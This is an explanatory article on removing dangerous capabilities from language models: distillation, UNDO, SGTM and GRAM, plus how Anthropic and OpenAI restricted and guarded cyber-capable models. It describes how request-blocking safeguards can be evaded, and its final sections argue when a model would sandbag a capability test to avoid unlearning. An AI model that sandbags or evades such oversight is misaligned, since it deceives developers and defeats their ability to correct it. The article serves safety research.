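### Why fresh weights help

A toy model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's ability in Korean is *g* × *k*, where *k* is the knowledge stored in the model and *g* is how much of it reaches the output. The bilingual model has *g* = 1 and *k* = 1. Imitating a teacher with no Korean ability only requires *g* × *k* to be 0, so training can set *g* to 0 and leave *k* at 1. A student with random weights starts with both numbers near zero, say 0.01, and training it to imitate the teacher doesn't raise either.

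Now retrain both models until their ability is close to 1, using the loss (1 − *g* × *k*)²/2 and a step size of 0.1. Each step changes the two numbers by

change in *g* = 0.1 × (1 − *g* × *k*) × *k*

change in *k* = 0.1 × (1 − *g* × *k*) × *g*

In the former bilingual model, the first step raises *g* by 0.1, because *k* is still 1. In the fresh student, the first step raises each number by only 0.001. The former bilingual model regains half its ability after 6 steps, while the fresh student needs 48 to reach the same level. Real networks are much more complicated, but a small change to their weights can also have a large effect if the other weights the ability needs are already in place.

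### Distillation after unlearning

Lee and colleagues had trained an English-only model to use as the teacher. A developer would normally have no such model, so the team also tried teachers that had gone through ordinary unlearning with gradient difference, RMU or MaxEnt, which trains a model to treat all next tokens as equally likely on forget texts. In each case, a student distilled from the unlearned model relearned much more slowly than the unlearned model itself, sometimes almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

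The student can learn from the original training data, Korean included, because it is imitating a teacher that fails on Korean. The developer therefore only has to label the texts used for unlearning, which were less than 0.01% of the training data in these experiments. Filtering would require labeling all the training data.

However, the student's quality depends on the teacher's. In the arithmetic test, RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on the problems it was meant to keep and 6.8% on those it was meant to lose, while MaxEnt left it with 80% and 1.3%. Distillation still helped after RMU, but less than after MaxEnt.

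Distilling into random weights also amounts to training a new model. Lee and colleagues found a cheaper version, UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then uses distillation to repair it. The damaged weights are

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × noise

With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = 1 and β = 1 the model starts again from random weights. Suppose α is 0.6, β is 0.1, a weight is 0.5 and its noise value is 0.2. The new weight is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212, so at these settings the method mainly shrinks the weights. The noise mattered much less than α, and shrinking the weights without noise also worked.

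The developer then distils from the undamaged teacher until the damaged copy regains at least 95% of the teacher's performance on what it should keep. More damage slows relearning of the removed capability but takes longer to repair. For Korean, even α = 0.2 helped noticeably, and robustness rose roughly in line with computation. Arithmetic needed an α of about 0.55 for a meaningful gain. At its strongest, UNDO matched the robustness of a model trained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation needed to train such a model. This is in addition to the computation already used to train the original model.

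The results on dangerous knowledge were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model with about two billion weights, and attacked it in seven ways. UNDO slowed relearning on WMDP's biology and cyber questions, but it lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability. They think they repaired the model too little, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as it was originally trained on. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that more repair would fix the problem. The best results so far come from small models and from subjects that are easy to separate, such as Korean and English, which have much less in common than hacking and programming do.

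The method would cost least where a developer already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run, because removing the capability from the large model first would add little expense.

### Selective gradient masking

Filtering depends on labels, and good labels are hard to get for billions of documents. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Removing every flagged document would discard more harmless documents than hazardous ones and still leave 2% of the hazardous ones in the training data.

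Their alternative, *selective gradient masking* (SGTM), is a form of gradient routing. In each layer, they reserve a small part of the network for the dangerous subject. In their main test this was 64 of 4,096 neurons and one of 32 attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens. The rest of the procedure depends on how a text is labelled:

| Training text | Prediction | Update |
|---|---|---|
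| Labelled dangerous | Uses the whole network | Changes only the reserved weights |
| Labelled safe | Uses the network with the reserved weights set to zero | Changes only the other weights |
| Unlabelled | Uses the whole network | Can change all the weights |

Suppose a virology text produces a gradient that would change a reserved weight by 0.2 and an ordinary weight by 0.4. If the text is labelled dangerous, the program replaces the 0.4 with zero, so only the reserved weight changes. The safe texts train the network to work without the reserved weights, so the developer can permanently set them to zero at the end.

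The form of gradient routing that researchers tried in 2024 blocked the signal as it passed back through the network. This also distorted the updates to weights that were supposed to learn. SGTM calculates the full gradient first and then discards the unwanted parts, which does less damage to general ability.

### Dangerous texts that the labels miss

SGTM can tolerate some labelling mistakes because of *absorption*. Once labelled texts have taught the reserved weights a subject, an unlabelled text on that subject tends to change the same weights. When Shilov and colleagues turned off the masking and measured how much each text would change the network, texts on the forgotten subject mainly affected the reserved weights. The difference between these texts and others was much weaker in the ordinary weights, so the size of the updates may not fully explain absorption.

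They measured how much knowledge still leaks into the ordinary weights by training a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, without a label. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it. The leakage was therefore

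965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

With filtering, the leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from every text the filter misses. With SGTM, it stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and it fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. If this trend continued, SGTM would be more useful for larger models, but the models tested are thousands of times smaller than today's frontier models.

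### Removing biology from Wikipedia

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They took the labels from Wikipedia's topic classifier, which gives each article one main subject, so the biology in an article on medicine would go unlabelled. They compared SGTM with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict filter that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

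The table gives each model's loss of ability as a share of training. A loss of 38% means an unfiltered model could have done equally well with 38% less training. The last column gives the number of fine-tuning steps that brought biology ability back to the unfiltered model's level.

| Method | Biology lost | Neighbouring subjects lost | General knowledge lost | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
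| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |

The filtered models gained general knowledge because they trained on other articles in the time that filtering freed. A model unlearned with RMU relearned biology in 50 steps, while the SGTM model took seven times as many.

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and did less damage to neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. But the weak filter looks like the better choice in this test, since it removed nearly as much biology knowledge and did much less damage to medicine and chemistry. Shilov and colleagues argue that more capable models learn from fewer examples, so the few texts that escape a weak filter could do more harm in a frontier model. Their models were too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP, so they could only measure how well the models predicted text.

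SGTM's slightly weaker general ability could also have slowed its relearning. When Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with filtered models trained for less time to match its general ability, the later part of SGTM's recovery looked much like the weak filter's.

Models that store biology separately are also useful for studying unlearning. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) used SGTM to make such models from the same kind of Wikipedia data. It concludes that unlearning does more harm to other abilities when a model stores the subjects together. This supports part of Shone and Dunlap's argument about shared neurons, and suggests that separating subjects during training could make later unlearning less damaging.

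### Modules that a developer can switch off

SGTM produces a model with one subject removed, but different users may need different versions. A biosecurity laboratory might need virology, another customer might need cybersecurity, and the general public might get a model without virology. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), written at AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, presents *gradient-routed auxiliary modules* (GRAM), a method designed to provide all these versions from one training run.

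GRAM adds a small group of neurons, or module, to each layer for every dangerous subject. The modules sit beside the layer's main block of neurons, the core. If *h* is the input to this part of the layer, the output is

output = core(*h*) + *m*₁ × module₁(*h*) + *m*₂ × module₂(*h*) + …

where each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off.

When the model trains on a virology text, the forward pass, which produces the prediction, uses the core and the virology module, so the module only has to add what the model's general knowledge lacks. The backward pass, which updates the weights, always changes the virology module but changes the shared weights only some of the time, with a probability of one half in the main experiment. A higher probability makes the model better at virology but leaves more virology outside the module. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic's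 summary for general readers, instead describes the shared weights as frozen during training on virology texts.

Training on general text always updates the shared weights. In the main experiment, it also turns on and updates a randomly chosen module with a probability of one in five. This trains the shared weights to work well whether or not a module is on.

The main experiment trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each of the four modules can be on or off, which gives 16 settings.

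### How GRAM compares with filtering

Roland and colleagues compare models by *compute ratio*, the share of an ordinary model's training run needed to reach the same performance. A ratio of 1 means a model performs as well as the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.6 means it performs as well as that model did 60% of the way through training.

Five of GRAM's settings, one with all modules off and four with a single module on, were compared with five separately filtered models. GRAM closely matched the filtered models on general text, the kept subjects and the removed subjects, using a fifth of the training compute. It was also about as resistant as they were to fine-tuning on the removed subjects, while a model unlearned with MaxEnt recovered most of what it had lost.

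An earlier test on children's stories shows the size of these effects. The model had 26 million weights and one module for each of four story topics. These are the average compute ratios on the removed topics:

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The ratios are high even for filtering, presumably because a story about aliens shares most of its language with every other story.

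The attacks on GRAM were much weaker than those on the Deep Ignorance models. In the test with dangerous subjects, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned on about half a million tokens for each removed subject, compared with 300 million in O'Brien and colleagues' attack. Roland and colleagues meant their attack to represent someone with limited means, and they expect a larger one to recover part of the capability, even from a filtered model.

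GRAM did better than filtering when half the labels were removed at random. Its compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. The same absorption effect that helps SGTM probably explains this. But real labelling errors are unlikely to be random. A classifier might miss the same unusual kind of virology paper every time, leaving the module with few labelled examples of it to learn from. Roland and colleagues list this as a question for future work.

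A simpler method did almost as well as GRAM in the main experiment. It trains a model on filtered data and then teaches it each dangerous subject through a *low-rank adapter* (LoRA), a small set of extra matrices that the developer can remove. GRAM handled missing labels better, and its modules worked well together. With all four switched on, it did as well on virology as with the virology module alone, whereas combining the adapters worsened performance on every subject.

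### Results up to five billion weights

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. Larger models lost a greater share of their ability in the removed subjects, and fine-tuning restored less of it.

This trend is encouraging, but it comes from comparing each model with an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that, in absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. Capability thresholds are also absolute, so a large model could lose a bigger share of its virology knowledge than a small one and still know enough to cross the threshold.

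The improvement in resistance to fine-tuning is partly a result of the test's design. The attacker had half a million tokens at every model size, while the amount of training data grew with the model. The two largest sizes were also run only once each because of the cost.

Anthropic says that GRAM has not been used in any of its production models and that "we're not sure it ever will be". One reason for caution is that the experiments stopped before the model was trained to follow instructions, so nobody knows whether that training would preserve the separation or spread knowledge from the modules into the rest of the network. Another is that GRAM would complicate an already complicated training process.

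Roland and colleagues found that gradually turning a module's output up from zero restored the capability to its normal level. This makes it easy to serve different customers from the developer's own servers. Before an open-weight release, however, the developer would have to delete the module, because anyone could switch it back on if it were only switched off.

### What can wait for a high score

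In the running example, the developer finished training a model and then found that it scored 80% on a cyberattack test. The developer's options then depend on how it trained the model.

| Approach | Decision needed before training | Response to a high score | Main cost in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Which texts to remove | Filter and train again | Under 1% of training computation for the filter, plus a new training run if the decision comes late |
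| Distillation after unlearning | None | Unlearn, then distil | 60–80% of the computation for training on filtered data |
| SGTM | Which subject gets reserved weights | Delete those weights | About 5% of training computation, and some loss in neighbouring subjects |
| GRAM | Which subjects get modules | Switch off or delete a module | Up to 10% more active neurons in each layer's main block |

Only distillation after unlearning can deal with a capability that nobody expected. If a GRAM model with modules for virology and nuclear physics turns out to be dangerously good at hacking, there is no hacking module to delete.

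For a subject that the developer did expect, SGTM and GRAM let the developer postpone part of the decision until after training. The developer can test the model with the capability present, see the 80%, delete the relevant weights and test again. Filtering doesn't allow this, because the developer never sees what the model could have done if it had trained on the missing texts.

The test before deletion can be misleading with SGTM, though. Strict SGTM teaches the dangerous subject inefficiently, since only a tiny part of the network can learn from the labelled texts. In the Wikipedia experiment, the model before deletion was only as good at biology as an ordinary model could have become with 85% less training. A low score at that stage might only show that SGTM is a poor way to teach biology. Shilov and colleagues found that looser masking largely fixed the inefficiency and still allowed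 strong removal, with little effect on other subjects.

### Regaining knowledge from documents, tools and reasoning

All four approaches face the objection that a capable model doesn't need to have memorised a fact if it can look it up or work it out. O'Brien and colleagues tested part of this objection on their own filtered models. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of papers in the WMDP biology forget set. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt, and a model with a search tool could find such texts itself.

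O'Brien and colleagues reply that filtering should be one of several layers of defence. When they added Circuit Breaking to the filtered models, the models resisted giving the right answer even when given the abstract. But no combination of defences they tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. Circuit Breaking therefore adds little against a determined attacker if the model is open-weight, since anyone can do both. It is more useful when the developer hosts the model and controls who can fine-tune it.

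The test also only required models to find an answer in a short abstract, which is much easier than learning a field from hundreds of papers and turning it into a working plan. The result shows that filtered models can use dangerous facts that someone gives them, but not whether they could make up for their lack of training in virology. More capable models should be better at making up for it, so the protection from filtering will probably weaken over time.

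Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have the same weakness and also recommend it as one layer among several. On the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models could keep learning after release or derive the missing knowledge themselves. Roland and colleagues addressed the case where someone puts large amounts of virology in the prompt. They said the developer of a closed model could monitor the prompt and step in before the model gave dangerous instructions. The attacker would also need more computation, because the model might have to read millions of tokens of material it would otherwise have learned in training.

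The point about monitoring holds for closed models, because a request that includes many virology papers is easier to notice than a short question to a model that already knows the answer. It doesn't help with an open-weight model running on someone else's computer. The reply also leaves out models that keep learning after release. Such a model could store what it reads in its weights, so a later prompt might contain nothing suspicious.

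When a model derives knowledge by reasoning, there may be no documents to monitor, so the developer would have to watch its chain of thought. If Roger is right about which knowledge is hard to rediscover, keeping knowledge out of the weights would protect for longer in virology than in hacking. A model can look for flaws in software by reading and running the code, but it would need a laboratory to find out how a virus behaves.

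## What developers have done when a model proved too capable

Researchers have tested most unlearning methods on fairly small models, but AI companies have had to deal with much larger models that proved very good at something dangerous. Anthropic's handling of cyberattack skills in 2026 is the best-documented case, because the company publishes long test reports, called system cards, with its models. It restricted access to one model, experimented with reducing the skill in a second, and avoided deliberate cyber training for several others.

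### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to offer its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. The model's *System Card* (2026) explains that, with very little human guidance, the model could find and exploit zero-days, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave access to a few organisations that maintain important software, on terms that limited its use to cybersecurity work.

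In the running example, the developer acts because a score of 80% is above a threshold of 60%. Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview was less mechanical. Anthropic tested the model on 35 problems from Cybench, a set of hacking-competition challenges, and it solved each one in all ten attempts. A perfect score can't show how far a model's ability extends, so Anthropic relied more on what the model could do to real software.

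Anthropic states in a footnote that the restriction also didn't follow from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework that contains its capability thresholds. When Anthropic released its next model, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz remarked in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026) that the company still hadn't added cyber to the key risks it considers in release decisions.

Restricting access leaves the model unchanged, which suited this case because the partners wanted to use its hacking skills to find and fix flaws. Unlearning those skills would have made the model useless to them. Anthropic monitored their requests for signs of misuse but didn't block any.

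### An attempt to reduce the skill in Opus 4.7

A week later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone. Anthropic said in the announcement that the model was less advanced at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, and that during training "we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". "Differentially" presumably means Anthropic tried to reduce cyber skills more than other skills, which is also the aim of capability unlearning.

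The announcement doesn't describe the method or report a measured effect. Anthropic might have filtered the training data, changed the tasks used in training, or used some form of unlearning. It apparently didn't use GRAM, since the company says none of its production models use it.

Opus 4.7 scored far below Mythos Preview on cyber tests, but Mythos Preview was the more capable model in general and would probably have been ahead anyway. The previous model in the same line, Opus 4.6, is a better comparison. Mowshowitz quotes these results from the Opus 4.7 system card:

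| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| CyberGym | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Firefox, partial exploit | 22.8% | 45.2% | not quoted |
| Firefox, full exploit | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |

In each of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, the model reads a description of a known flaw in a real program and has to trigger it. In the Firefox test, the model gets a collection of crashes from an old version of the browser and has to turn one into a working attack. The test omits some of the browser's defences.

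Anthropic rated the cyber skills of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 as "roughly similar", and Mowshowitz agreed. The reduction may have had some effect. Opus 4.7 was clearly better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering, which would normally make it better at hacking too, yet its CyberGym score didn't rise. But the share of partial Firefox exploits doubled, which is hard to reconcile with a strong reduction. The full exploits provide almost no evidence either way, because there were only two successes against three in 250 attempts.

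The scores also vary too much between sources to reveal a small effect. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic had given Opus 4.6 only 67% on CyberGym. Using that figure, Opus 4.7 would have gained six points instead of losing one. The partial Firefox score for Opus 4.7 is 45.2% in Mowshowitz's account and 35.2% in a later system card.

Anthropic could attribute a gap in hacking scores to the reduction only by comparing Opus 4.7 with a copy trained the same way but without it. A relearning test could then show whether the method had removed the skill or suppressed it. The simplest reading of the published scores is that Opus 4.7 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, and that the experiment may have had little effect.

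### Leaving out cyber training

Anthropic described a simpler approach for its next models. In the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026), the company says that it did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks, and that any skill the model has at them probably comes from general improvement. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had withheld this training on purpose, as it had with Opus 4.8. Anthropic also said that it had not optimised a smaller model, Sonnet 5, for cybersecurity.

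Giving a model no practice at hacking tasks is a much weaker measure than data filtering, because the model can still read about hacking in its training data. It also gets plenty of practice at programming, which involves many of the same skills.

Anthropic used three main tests to compare these models, all with its safeguards switched off:

- **OSS-Fuzz** gives the model about 830 starting points in open-source programs and no hints about where the flaws are. The model has to find a flaw and then gain as much control over the program as it can.
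- **The Firefox test** is the one described above, with 250 attempts.
- **ExploitBench** gives the model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It breaks an attack into 16 steps and counts how many the model completes.

The table combines results from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 and from the one for Opus 5.

| Model | OSS-Fuzz, any flaw found | OSS-Fuzz, programs fully hijacked | Firefox, at least partial exploit | Firefox, full exploit | ExploitBench, average steps |
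|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 76.7% | 12 | 86.8% | 70.8% | 9.90 |
| Opus 4.7 | not given | 0 | 35.2% | 1.2% | 3.66 |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.5% | 0 | 68.8% | 8.8% | 5.45 |
| Mythos 5 | 80% | 13 | 90.0% | 88.4% | 10.80 |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 | 87.2% | 52.4% | 10.14 |

The ExploitBench settings differed slightly between the two system cards, but this seems to matter little, since Opus 4.8 averaged 5.45 steps in one and 5.56 in the other.

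Anthropic's models improved very quickly at cyber tasks even without deliberate cyber training. Opus 4.8 produced 22 full Firefox exploits and Opus 5 produced 131. In April, Anthropic had considered another model, Mythos Preview, too dangerous for general release. In July, Opus 5 found flaws in slightly more programs than Mythos Preview and completed slightly more steps on ExploitBench, but it was still behind Mythos Preview at producing full exploits in the other two tests.

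General ability seems to matter much more than the training policy. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 were trained under the same policy, but Sonnet 5 averaged 4.18 steps on ExploitBench and never completed a full attack, while Opus 5 completed 99 full attacks. Avoiding cyber training may delay the capability, but these results suggest it can't prevent a strong programming model from acquiring it.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

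Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. In the Firefox test, 98% of Mythos 5's attempts that got at least partway ended in a full exploit, compared with 60% of Opus 5's. The OSS-Fuzz results were similar, with 4 full hijacks by Opus 5 and 13 by Mythos 5, although that is a small sample.

The missing training could explain this gap, since a model that has practised programming but not hacking should be better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Finding a flaw is close to ordinary debugging, because the model reads code and looks for something the programmer overlooked. Exploiting a flaw is more specialised. The attacker may have to turn a crash into control over a small piece of memory, then use that to get around the program's defences before running their own code.

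But a model that was slightly weaker overall would show the same pattern. Suppose that finding a flaw takes one difficult step and exploiting it takes ten more, and that one model succeeds at each step 99% of the time and another 95%. They are nearly level at finding flaws. At completing all ten steps of the exploit, the figures are

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% and 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

A small difference in reliability becomes a large gap on long tasks. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Opus 5 is close to Mythos 5 on exploit-writing tests when both get two hours, but falls behind when they get six. A difference in reliability over long tasks explains this at least as well as missing knowledge does. Among older models, Opus 4.8 was similarly not far behind Mythos Preview at partial Firefox exploits but managed far fewer full ones.

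However, according to Anthropic, Opus 5 matches or beats Mythos 5 on many tests outside cybersecurity. If the two models are about equally capable overall, general weakness is a less convincing explanation for the cyber gap. The missing cyber training may therefore account for part of the gap, provided that Mythos 5 did receive such training. If it didn't, the policy was the same for both models and can't explain the difference.

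The Firefox percentages also call for some caution, because Anthropic found that nearly all of Mythos Preview's successful attacks used the same two bugs. The 250 attempts are therefore far from independent tests of hacking skill, and a model could raise its score a great deal by learning to exploit one more bug.

A weakness in writing exploits may not limit an attacker much. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, tried an early version of Opus 5 on simulated computer networks with common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords. Overall, the model performed about as well as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. It completed an attack on a simulated company network in eight out of ten attempts. On a harder network with basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any other model the institute had tested, though it completed fewer steps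 on average than the two Mythos models.

The institute concluded that Opus 5 could attack small company networks with weak security once it was inside them. It drew no strong conclusion about industrial control systems, where Opus 5 made limited progress. Unlike the simulated networks, real ones may have people actively defending them.

### Blocking requests to a capable model

Anthropic relied mainly on safeguards that leave the skill in the weights. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes it as the same model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards. The headline is misleading because Fable 5 has the cyber capabilities, but when a user asks for help with a cyberattack, the system passes the request to Opus 4.8, a weaker model.

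Opus 5 has a similar two-stage system. A probe reads the model's activations during every conversation. If it detects something suspicious, a separate language model decides whether to block the exchange. Anthropic trained this second model partly on automatically generated attacks, so the company can prepare for new ones without retraining Opus 5.

The effect of such blocking is easy to measure, because Anthropic can run the same model with the safeguards on and off. Anthropic reports the following results for an earlier version of the system:

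| Test | Model | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Opus 4.7 | 73.1% | 7.1% |
| CyberGym | Opus 4.8 | 78.8% | 1.0% |
| Firefox, at least partial exploit | Opus 4.7 | 35.2% | 0% |
| Firefox, at least partial exploit | Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 0% |

These drops are far larger than any the Opus 4.7 training experiment could have caused. But they make the protection look stronger than it is, because a real attacker would try to disguise the request, for instance by splitting it into harmless-looking parts.

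Blocking also lets a developer allow one task while preventing a similar one, which unlearning probably can't do. Anthropic allows Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, so that customers can check their own programs. It blocks the model from doing the same in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software, because attackers are more likely to work with those. The two tasks require much the same understanding, so a developer would struggle to remove one ability and keep the other. Anthropic can also lift some of the blocks for security professionals it has approved.

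The weakness of this approach is that the protection is separate from the model, so someone who stole the weights of Opus 5 could run it without the probe or the second model.

Anthropic says Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the strongest cyber capabilities of any models it has released, and it launched Opus 5.5 with safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1. In its most capable models, then, the company is still letting this capability grow and trying to control who can use it.

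### OpenAI's response to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had to make a similar decision in September 2026. Its safety framework, unlike Anthropic's, has formal levels for cyber capability. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the highest level, Critical.

OpenAI responded by limiting access to the model's full cyber capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI also set out plans to extend access and loosen the cyber safeguards for some users through a programme called Daybreak, which it can do only if the capability is still in the weights.

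Only one of the two companies acted under a formal cyber threshold, but they chose much the same remedy. Neither relied on unlearning, probably for three main reasons. Both companies wanted defenders to benefit from the skill, both run their strongest models on servers where they can check requests, and unlearning methods have done poorly in relearning tests.

### Unlearning as a response to a threshold

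There is no well-documented public case of a developer testing a finished model, finding it too capable and unlearning the capability before release. The Opus 4.7 experiment is the closest, but Anthropic made the change during training, and the alarming results it had published came from a different model, Mythos Preview.

Li and colleagues thought biology the most suitable subject for unlearning, and Anthropic has formal capability thresholds for it. The lower one, CB-1, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has crossed this threshold, so it treats Opus 5 as if it has.

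The protections it lists for this threshold are:

- classifiers that block dangerous exchanges as they happen
- controls on who can get an exemption from the classifiers
- rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards, and monitoring for misuse
- plans for responding quickly to new jailbreaks
- security to prevent theft of the weights

None of these changes what the model knows. The last one is especially important, since the others stop working if the weights are stolen.

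This cautious approach also makes the test score less important because, as Anthropic points out, it matters less whether a model has crossed the threshold once the protections are in place. If Opus 5 had scored too low on a CB-1 test, by accident or by sandbagging, Anthropic would still have applied the protections, because weaker models already had them.

A falsely low score would matter more at the next threshold, CB-2, which covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic decided Opus 5 had not reached CB-2, partly because evidence other than the automated tests suggested Mythos 5 was still stronger in this area. That would have been hard to tell from the automated tests alone, because Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on them and slightly better on some.

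## The argument that a model would have reason to resist

A badly designed test can produce a falsely low score, but a model that scored low on purpose would need a reason. Since 2008, AI researchers and philosophers have argued that almost any goal could give it one. A system pursuing a goal usually does better with its abilities than without them, so if it can foresee that it will lose an ability by scoring high, it has a reason to score low. The people who developed this argument mostly wrote about attempts to switch off imagined future machines or change their goals. Applying it to language models and unlearning requires some further assumptions.

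### Why most goals favour keeping one's abilities

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain drives, by which he meant tendencies that appear unless something explicitly counteracts them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) is a robot that only wants to play chess. It will try to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it would then play no more chess. It will also try to improve its own software, because a better algorithm helps in every future game. The talk is about gaining abilities, but the same reasoning applies to losing them, since a robot that forgot how to play endgames would play worse from then on.

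Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, *instrumental convergence*. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues for the sake of something else. Bostrom argues that a few such goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list includes survival, keeping one's final goals, better reasoning and more knowledge. He also argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. If so, developers can't assume that a very capable system will have goals that suit them.

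Bostrom qualifies this argument by noting that an ability's usefulness depends on the agent's goals and situation. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own, and keeping knowledge can take more resources than it is worth. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. In the standard formal model, information that will never affect any of an agent's decisions has no value to it. A language model that expected to answer only questions about hotel bookings would therefore lose nothing by forgetting virology. Hacking skills are useful for many more goals than virology, because so much of what a model does involves computers.

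Some philosophers doubt that instrumental convergence holds as widely as Bostrom thought. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that one critic, Gallow, still finds some bias towards keeping one's desires and towards choices that leave more choices open later. Losing a skill removes some of those later choices, so Gallow's view still gives the argument some support. But *The Veto Variable* accepts that the direction of an incentive isn't enough to predict behaviour without knowing its strength.

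### Opposition to being changed

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though a rational agent has reasons to resist by default. A corrigible system at least tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it stays correctable as it changes itself or builds other systems. A model that sandbagged to avoid unlearning would be deceiving its developer to prevent an alteration.

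Soares and colleagues expect a goal-directed agent to resist having its goal changed. Suppose an agent chooses the actions it expects to maximise *U*, a number that measures how good an outcome is. If its programmers replace *U* with a different measure, the agent will no longer try to maximise *U*, and *U* will usually end up lower. The agent counts this as a loss because *U* is the only standard it has when it judges the change. Learning that the programmers never intended it to have *U* doesn't alter this.

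Unlearning takes away some of the agent's means but leaves its goals alone, so the altered agent would still work for the same things, only less effectively. For most agents, this should be a smaller loss than a change of goal, and the reason to resist should be weaker.

An agent may also accept a loss to avoid a bigger one. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) suggests that a system defeated in war would accept changes that preserved some of its original goals if the alternative was destruction. A model might likewise prefer losing one skill to not being released at all.

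### What has to be true of the model

For a model to have a reason to sandbag on a capability test, five conditions have to hold:

- It knows, or guesses, that a high score on this test leads to unlearning.
- It cares about what happens after the test.
- It values the capability, or something the capability would help it do.
- It can control its score.
- It expects that the developer probably won't catch it.

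"Caring" and "valuing" mean only that the model chooses its answers partly based on what it predicts they will lead to, which needn't involve feelings.

A model could learn about unlearning from published papers and safety frameworks in its training data. But if it knew what developers had done so far, it would expect a high score to lead to restricted access and blocked requests rather than unlearning. Unlearning could also help remove this knowledge, since Roger's list of things worth removing includes facts about the model's own situation.

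A model needs some skill to control its score. In the running example, the model would score 80% and the threshold is 60%. To score just below the threshold, it has to deliberately answer wrongly on about a quarter of the questions it would have got right, or slightly more than 20 in every 100 questions on the test. It also has to recognise which questions belong to the dangerous-capability test and know roughly where the threshold is.

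The five conditions aren't independent. A more capable model would probably know more about its situation, predict consequences better and control its answers more precisely, so several conditions could start to hold at around the same time. If each condition had an even chance of holding, treating them as independent would give about a 3% chance that all five hold, which is probably too low.

### When underperforming pays

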